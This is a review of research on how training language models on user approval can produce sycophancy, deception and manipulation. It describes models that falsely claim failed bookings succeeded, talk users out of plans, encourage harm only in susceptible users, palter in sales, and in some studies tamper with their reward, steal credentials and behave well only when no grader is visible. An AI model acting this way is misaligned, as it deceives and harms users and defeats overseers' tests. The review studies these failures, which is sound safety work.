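In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users. The conversations they liked most were marked thumbs up, and the ones they liked least were marked thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made the model more likely to give answers like those marked thumbs up and less likely to give answers like those marked thumbs down. KTO suits this feedback because it learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need comparisons between answers. The retrained model then talked to more users in the next round.

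At the start, the model behaved well except in some cases of action advice. KTO has no special way to search for new behaviour and relies on random variation in the model's answers. Williams and colleagues were therefore surprised that the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and that the behaviour became more extreme as training went on. Small differences between answers were apparently enough, because if a slightly more encouraging answer earns a thumbs up, the next round starts from a slightly more encouraging model.

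The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Harmful influence emerged even though training optimized for rewards only one or two turns ahead, which fits Carroll and colleagues' earlier argument that some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, so it remains unclear whether optimizing further ahead makes the harm worse.

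### The failed booking and the first cigarette

In the booking setting, as in Lang and colleagues' installation example, only the assistant sees the error message. Admitting the error tends to get a thumbs down, while falsely claiming success gets a thumbs up, so the lie is a case of deceptive inflation. If the user could also see the booking tool's output, the lie would not get a thumbs up.

The assistant also learned responses other than lying. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more details. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who decides to stay at home has no reason to complain about a failed booking. In this case, the same hidden error led the assistant to improve its rating by changing what the user wanted.

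In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The assistant answers, the user decides and acts, and their later ratings depend partly on how they feel about it. Williams and colleagues specified that users who do the harmful thing enjoy it, so they are in a better mood when they rate the rest of the conversation. The assistant can therefore get higher ratings by persuading users to do it.

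This user reads every message, and none of the assistant's work is hidden from them. Their thumbs up accurately reflects how they feel, so seeing the assistant's tools wouldn't change the rating. The case is closer to Carroll and colleagues' model, in which a system scores higher by moving the person into a state where they rate more generously. The user might give a very different rating a year later, but that rating is never used in training.

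Williams and colleagues call the advice setup unrealistic because it makes every user enjoy the harmful choice. They argue that the setup could still matter for the minority who would enjoy that choice, if a model can learn to recognise them.

In therapy talk and on political questions, the assistant needs to influence users even less, because they already want approval and it only has to learn what they want to hear.

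### When 2% of users reward harm

Many people who talk to a chatbot about their problems would rather hear a difficult truth than have it endorse a bad idea. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in therapy talk into two groups, only one of which rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Claude wrote the background stories, which implied that these susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others could make their own decisions.

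Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the susceptible group got smaller.

The model can win approval from both groups because it can tell them apart. It would lose the approval of 98 users in 100 if it encouraged everyone, and of the other two if it encouraged nobody, but it loses no approval by encouraging only those two. A model with no information about its users couldn't do this. With so few susceptible users, it would get the most approval by behaving well with all of them.

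Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the background stories didn't mention gullibility, and that the exact difference between the groups didn't matter. This is important because real users don't introduce themselves as gullible, so stories that did could have made the task too easy. The model still needs some reliable difference to detect. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may well have one. A model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

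Selective harm is also harder to find. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a model gives harmful advice to all of them and to nobody else. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing no harmful advice. If they see one or two bad answers, they may dismiss them as accidents.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of good and bad answers. This had little effect in therapy conversations, even when 75% of the training data came from those collections.

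The second approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Three versions used a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth, training used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

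In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini detected false statements more easily than discouraging remarks about the weather, and such remarks still avoided a thumbs down. Users might never notice this manipulation, whereas they would probably discover a lie about a booking when they had no ticket.

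The filter failed for another reason in therapy talk and political questions. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful conversations and removed a large share of the data, but the model still learned clearly harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Presumably the more encouraging borderline answers still earned more approval, so each round pushed the model further in the same direction.

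### Tests that missed the change

Harmful behaviour learned in one variation of a setting carried over to the other variations, and often to other settings, yet standard tests could miss it. When Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often hardly changed, even when every user in training had been susceptible. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

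The benchmarks probably missed the change because their questions don't contain the cues the model learned to respond to. A test of the therapy model would need users who seem dependent on the chatbot and want to do something harmful.

Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

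Language models that read conversations like those used in training recognised the harm when it was obvious but often missed it in the booking and advice settings. Normally only the developer can run this check, because an outside tester doesn't know what the training conversations looked like.

Reading the model's reasoning was an unreliable alternative. Williams and colleagues took a therapy model trained with 10% susceptible users and had it write out private reasoning before each answer, which it had not done during training. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and rarely stated a plan to win approval. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

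### A sales assistant with information the customer lacks

In an experiment with a simulated shop, the assistant has information that the customer lacks. The customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant can see a table of their features, in which some entries are unspecified. It has what it needs to answer honestly, and the customer can't check the answer. Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics tested the corresponding arrangement in the experiment with reading questions, where the policy would have the full story and the judge wouldn't.

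In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training on customer satisfaction changed such an assistant. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. They call the training RLHF, but no people supplied the ratings. The trained models came from *RLHS*, in which Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and the assistant was trained on about 10,000 of Llama's choices between pairs of conversations.

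For the test, Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one version, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it did not show whether the product had the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had it.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
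|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so the table also gives the share of positive claims for which the assistant had grounds. That share fell from 73% to 39%, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

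The false claims don't seem to come from confusion about the products. Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and recorded the probability it gave each answer, which they treat as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement to the customer. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly, and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model's claims had become less connected to its own answers about the products.

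Some of the misleading statements were paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its high risk. Before training, paltering and unverified claims harmed buyers about equally. After training, the average loss associated with paltering was 0.89, up from 0.49, on a scale where the best purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss the most harmful kind of misleading statement.

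The size of these effects seems to depend heavily on the shop setting. Liang and colleagues also tested the trained model on 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of assistant, where paltering, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric each rose by about 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop. Here too, language models labelled the responses. The automatic labels matched the majority verdict of human raters 70–90% of the time, but those raters agreed with one another only slightly about what counts as bullshit.

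The experiment fills the gap in the reading experiments by showing that training can favour persuasion even when the policy has the information to be honest. But the policy was persuading Llama-3.1-70B, and a real customer might be more suspicious of a shop assistant who says yes to everything.

### Trying the trained models on people

*RLHS* partly answers this doubt with a study in which 200 people shopped with assistants trained on the simulated ratings. The participants chose questions from a fixed set and read answers prepared in advance. They rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement, and all participants rated the assistant again.

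Half of them used an assistant trained on ratings the simulated customers gave immediately, and the other half used one trained on ratings they gave after seeing how a purchase turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
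| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

In their immediate ratings, people were about equally happy with both assistants, even though one led them to bad purchases and the other usually didn't. The simulated customers therefore weren't unusually gullible. The study had no group that used the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much harm the training added. It also covered only ten scenarios.

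The link between approval and deception was much weaker in a second experiment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, who chose between two versions of each message, and the models learned from the version most preferred. Unwanted content, such as misrepresentation, disinformation and populist rhetoric, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type.

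El and Zou report these increases in relative terms, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. With the other model, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

People also compared pairs of sales pitches, one from the original model and one from the trained model, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). What the model had learned from simulated customers therefore worked on real people too. But only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product, compared with 2.3% before training, so deception can explain very little of the preference. Most of the improvement must have come from better or more appealing writing.

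Two differences between the experiments might explain the gap. In the shop, the customer asks for one specific feature, and an honest answer often disappoints. A sales pitch can emphasise whatever is good about the product, so its writer has less to gain from lying. El and Zou's training was also fairly mild, with a single pass over the preferred messages.

### Correct ratings that strengthen an unwanted trait

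In the experiments so far, the rater either made a mistake or rewarded something harmful. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that training can also go wrong when raters judge quality correctly. A comparison records which answer is better but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to contain an unwanted trait, the ratings will favour that trait too.

To demonstrate this, they built a model with such a link. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer requests containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, about equally often. The word "AI" was a harmless stand-in for a bias.

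GPT-4.1 then acted as the rater and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by how helpful and harmless they were. When Hahm and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the training data paired the best of the four answers with the worst, and in 41.21% of these pairs only the better answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the worse one did. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%, so this part of the result doesn't depend on using a simulated rater.

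A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices learned to score answers higher when they contained the word "AI", and did so in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Training directly on the comparisons had the same effect.

Selection alone also strengthened the bias. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training of the policy. Hahm and colleagues tried this with a version of the model that linked quality and bias in all requests, whether or not they contained "can you". The table compares the results with the share expected if the reward model always picked an answer with "AI" when there was one. That share would be 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the share with a single answer, assuming p is the same for every request.

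| Number of answers (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of picked answers with "AI" | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Share if "AI" always won | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

The actual figures are close to the maximum. A trait the rater never asked for was spreading almost as fast as it would have under direct selection.

Hahm and colleagues used four public reward models that all preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling with these models still increased the policy's bias toward "AI", because this policy's answers with "AI" were better. The same procedure strengthened nine other traits, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, and statements about the model's wish to preserve itself.

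The size of the effect depends on how closely the trait and quality go together. Selecting from 16 answers raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when they were no better. The biased ratings can also affect other models. In two models with no built-in link, training against reward models that had learned from the biased data raised the share of biased answers from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%.

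Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features gave a poor trade-off. With one of them, the bias reached 100%. Two others kept it to at most 59% and 67%, but the answers also improved much less. This is expected if the only good answers available contain the bias.

Hahm and colleagues call the effect "alignment tampering", although the model has no plan and the rater isn't misled about quality. They built the link themselves and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Someone could create such a link deliberately by manipulating the training data. One might also arise naturally, for instance if a model's most careful answers happened to lean towards one political view. Better raters would not help in that case, because the ratings would already be correct.

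### From flattery to altering the reward itself

The models in these experiments raised their scores by changing what raters saw or believed, or by appealing to what they liked. A model that can edit files could instead change the program that calculates its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model rewarded for flattering people will go on to do this.

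They trained models on a series of tasks designed to lead from sycophancy to more serious ways of gaming the reward. Some models went on to alter files that defined a reward, but Williams and colleagues note that this was very rare. Hahm and colleagues add that the files played no part in the actual training. The result showed that models could progress from flattery to altering the reward, but gave little reason to expect 2024 models to do so often.

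*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found much more serious behaviour after a different kind of training. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew the model could cheat. It learned to cheat, and in later tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it also stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never carried out such attacks.

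The trained model's behaviour depended on whether it could see a way to score well. It appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader, or where no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. Williams and colleagues' therapy model behaved similarly, misbehaving only with users who seemed likely to reward it. Either model could therefore easily pass an ordinary safety test.

Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to such broad misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models at the UK's AI Security Institute to try to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which learn to cheat on programming tasks also misbehave on unrelated tests. Their models learned to cheat in most runs, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent.

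In one set of runs, the models first read invented documents that described the cheats. Those that then learned to cheat misbehaved in 5.7–12.8% of cases on average across the tests. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65%. In another set, the largest model misbehaved significantly less after training than before. The models and training methods differed from Anthropic's, and Golechha and colleagues don't know which difference matters.

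Both of these 2026 studies trained models on tasks with automatic graders. They show that rewarding a model for exploiting a weak grader can lead it to attack the grader, at least when the model is large and gets a lot of this training. They don't show that rewarding flattery has the same effect. The rare cases that Denison and colleagues found are still the most direct evidence on that question.

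## Studies of the raters: how stable are human judgements of model outputs?

Judging whether a system has distorted a rating requires some idea of what the rating would have been otherwise. An answer key provides this for a reading comprehension question, but for questions of taste, tone or harm, it depends on whether the rater had a view before seeing the output. Studies of raters suggest that people often form such judgements while they read, and that the outputs help to form them.

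### Scoring the same answer twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters give them too. Non-attitudes are at one end of their spectrum of ratings and carry no information about what the rater values. Preferences that raters construct on the spot are in the middle and carry some information, but may not last. Settled preferences are at the other end and stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

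Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, some people scored a chatbot's answer in the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

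In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. About four in five of the original pairs agreed to within 15 points, so these cases don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

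The less consistent raters were also more lenient. Removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the analysis, 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

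Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, but the scale may explain part of this. Someone who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 has little room to vary, so they will look more consistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Removing inconsistent raters might therefore remove lenient ones, whose opinions could be genuine. Whether such filtering produces a better reward model is still an open question.

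### Raters who miss a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and picked the better answer in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice in writing while the screen showed only one answer, labelled "You selected this response as the better one." The answer shown was the one they had picked in six of these cases and the one they had rejected in the other four.

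When Wu's participants were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had preferred it, they pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%). Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness, after a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of swaps. One of Wu's participants preferred an explanation of Lucifer's title "morning star" that referred to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

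The 91% figure makes the judgements look emptier than they were. Wu had language models sort the written explanations by which answer they described.

| What the participant's explanation did | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise or criticism | 35.5% |

So participants clearly adopted the swapped answer about a fifth of the time. In a third of cases, their reasons still fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about it. Some may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it, since 40% of participants showed awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

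Ordinary training uses the rater's original choice, without a swap, so 91% is not an error rate for training data either. A person can choose for good reasons and forget the choice a minute later. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is a more direct sign of unstable labels, though some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in taste.

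Swaps can also change what people want, apparently because believing they have already expressed a preference helps to create it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people carried a swapped preference for a face into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu tested 15 models as judges, and nine almost always objected when told they had picked the answer they had rejected. But when the user said the rejected answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, a typical model gave in 91.4% of the time.

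### How many wrong labels it takes

To test how unstable labels affect training, Wu randomly reversed a share of the labels in 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the result. In the smaller model, reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The larger model needed 32.6% for the same effect. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the preferred answer higher, barely changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 2.5 points with 20%.

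The Bradley-Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose raters prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in value of 2. If someone reverses a share s of the labels at random, A's share of wins becomes

0.88 × (1 − s) + 0.12 × s.

With s at 16.3%, A wins about 76% of the time and the reward model's score difference is about 1.1. With s at 30%, A wins 65% of the time and the difference is about 0.6. The difference keeps shrinking as s rises, but A scores higher until s reaches 50%, so a test that only checks which answer scores higher would miss the change.

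Smaller differences may do little harm by themselves. In the ideal solution described earlier, halving every score has the same effect as halving β, so training changes the model in the same direction, but less strongly. With limited data, though, the ranking of answers also becomes less accurate. Reversing 10% of labels changed which answer the smaller model scored higher in 11% of test pairs.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers' scores were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart left it largely intact. Wu argues that close calls are also where judgements are easiest to swap, which would make real errors worse than random ones, but his evidence for this comes from the language-model judges, not the 50 people.

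### Criteria that change with the outputs

Raters may also change their minds about what counts as good. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for the outputs of a language model, which had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Participants graded the outputs with a thumbs up or down and wrote down criteria for the checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but found out what their criteria were by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift".

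Five participants both wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and marked down any output that broke it. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

A rater who adds a criterion may simply have discovered something they cared about all along. Relaxing the proper-noun rule is more troubling, because the standard moved towards what the model produced. Raters who see a model make the same mistake often enough might come to accept it.

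One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, in order to match earlier grades. A rater can therefore be consistent on purpose, which is a problem for anyone who treats consistency as evidence of a settled preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues do.

Participants in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) similarly added criteria about formatting and readability after they saw some outputs. The paper raises the question of whether this is genuine drift or just a response to the peculiarities of those outputs. In training, the difference may not matter much, because the policy produces the outputs that raters respond to. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who confused one criterion with another over successive rounds. In one round, they found answers with several references more credible and dense answers more satisfying.

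These are small studies of people at work, and none trained a model on the shifting grades. But they suggest that a rater's standard can depend on the outputs they have already seen from the system.

### Flattery that earns approval and changes people

If model outputs can change the standards people use to judge them, they may also change people's views on other parts of their lives. Several experiments have measured both effects at once.

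Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as the opposite. In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from an online forum, where readers had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong, and then read one supportive or critical reply. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed that a human had written the reply.

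The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Rated quality of the answers | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed author | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
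| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and said they would be more likely to use it again. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human was answering changed sycophancy's effect on how people judged themselves.

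The same answers that got better ratings also left people less inclined to apologise, so training on those ratings would favour answers that have both effects. This is direct evidence that raters can both measure a system's outputs and be changed by them.

But the comparison makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from flattery, because the other assistant condemned people's behaviour, which may have made them feel guiltier than they otherwise would. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as support. In the live chats, nobody established who was right, so some of the people who refused to apologise may not have been at fault.

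Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral assistant. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues asked, but the result suggests that criticism may account for part of the earlier effect.

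Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which most of them discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. A rating at the end of a chat could hardly reveal this small drop. When another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

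### Approval without a change of mind

Approval and influence don't always go together. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that participants gave their views before and after the conversation, and that a control group talked about cats and dogs. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

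The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation caused most of the enjoyment. A system could therefore win approval with compliments without changing opinions much. But sycophantic answers often combine validation with one-sided facts, so they can change people's attitudes while winning their approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that versions of an assistant differed in how well they satisfied people but little in how often people changed their opinions. Two hundred people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the model without special instructions. People changed their opinions in 36–39% of discussions whichever version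 they had. The accuracy-first version lowered people's confidence more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6%. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest effects on opinion, and the instructions may have changed the assistant's warmth as well as its honesty.

The two sycophantic versions in this study got no better ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users most of the time. They got no worse ratings either, even though the more extreme one did much worse than the ordinary model in a separate test. After a simulated user had challenged it repeatedly, it still gave the right answer only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. Training on ratings like these would make a model neither more nor less sycophantic.

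Political questions and private quarrels have no agreed right answer, so it is debatable whether a change of mind is for the worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) avoids this difficulty with a task in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Both an ordinary chatbot and a deliberately sycophantic one raised people's confidence while making them less likely to find the rule.

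### Whether noise is something a system can exploit

Connecting unstable ratings with manipulation may seem an exaggeration, since a rater who gives a greeting 10 points and later 100 is merely inconsistent, and a person who responds to the wording of a question hasn't been tricked. Developers can average out random errors and fit more elaborate models to the rest, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist. They reply that a developer should discard a non-attitude but ask a better question when people are constructing their preferences, and that the developer can't tell from a single error rate which to do.

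A policy can exploit rater errors only if they depend on the answer itself, so these errors matter most for optimisation. Errors that come from the rating page can also bias the reward, and Wu cites a study in which simple changes of wording or display shifted raters' preferences, but a policy that only writes answers can't redesign the page.

Even a slight lean is enough. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, they are equally good, and raters pick the long one 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gives long answers an advantage of 0.2. The ideal solution multiplies their probability by e^(0.2β) before rescaling:

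| How hard training pushes (β) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers | 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |

If raters chose entirely at random, long answers would have no advantage, and their share would stay at 50% however strong the training. A 5-point bias toward long answers, too small to notice in a few dozen comparisons, can therefore change a model more than a lot of random inconsistency.

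By this standard, choice blindness is weak evidence of an exploitable flaw, because the experimenter made the swaps and nothing in the answers caused them. Raters' preferences for agreement, density and extra references are much better evidence, because a policy can produce answers with all three. Criteria drift could be exploitable too, if raters reliably relax their standards towards the outputs they see most.

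Noise still makes these biases more dangerous when it hides the difference between good and bad answers, because quality then does less to outweigh them. Reward models may also add biases. When Wu reversed half the labels, which left them with no information about quality, the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. When it had more answers to choose from, the ones it chose scored higher but were no better.

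The formal models of changing standards assume that a person has a definite standard at each moment, but a rater with a non-attitude doesn't have one. If raters form their standard while reading a system's answers, averaging over thousands of raters gives a precise estimate of the judgement that those answers tend to produce.

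## Evidence from deployed systems trained on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered people too much. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, far more than any experiment could recruit. But most public information about the causes comes from two posts that OpenAI published within about a week of the release.

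### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. In the longer of its two accounts, dated 2 May, OpenAI says it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. This time it wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

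Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, whose thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use seemed to favour the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't made sycophancy an explicit part of their testing, and none of the release checks measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

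The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had gone into the reward. If training had taught the model to please people at the expense of their interests, it would still have done well in the trial. The fixed prompts didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI admits they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The updated model's responses had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI linked to risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback among other signals that weekend, so feedback may have contributed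 to both the problem and its discovery.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second offers a more tentative explanation, which it calls an "early assessment".

| | What OpenAI reported | What it thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | The update added a reward based on them | They amplified the shift towards agreeable answers |
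| Main reward signal | It had kept sycophancy in check | The changes together weakened its influence |
| Memory | It makes sycophancy worse in some cases | OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect |
| Separate changes | Each had looked beneficial on its own | Each may have contributed once combined |

Neither account compares two models that differ only in the thumbs reward, so several explanations remain possible. Training on the ratings may have taught the model to flatter users. It may instead have done harm mainly by weakening the influence of the main reward, in which case adding some other signal might have done the same. The users in the trial may also have approved of the model because of its fresher data, despite the flattery.

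Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which discusses the episode, describes sycophantic models as tailoring responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". That may be what happened, but OpenAI's evidence does not establish it. The episode does show that a model can get good ratings from real users while behaving in ways its developer judges harmful.

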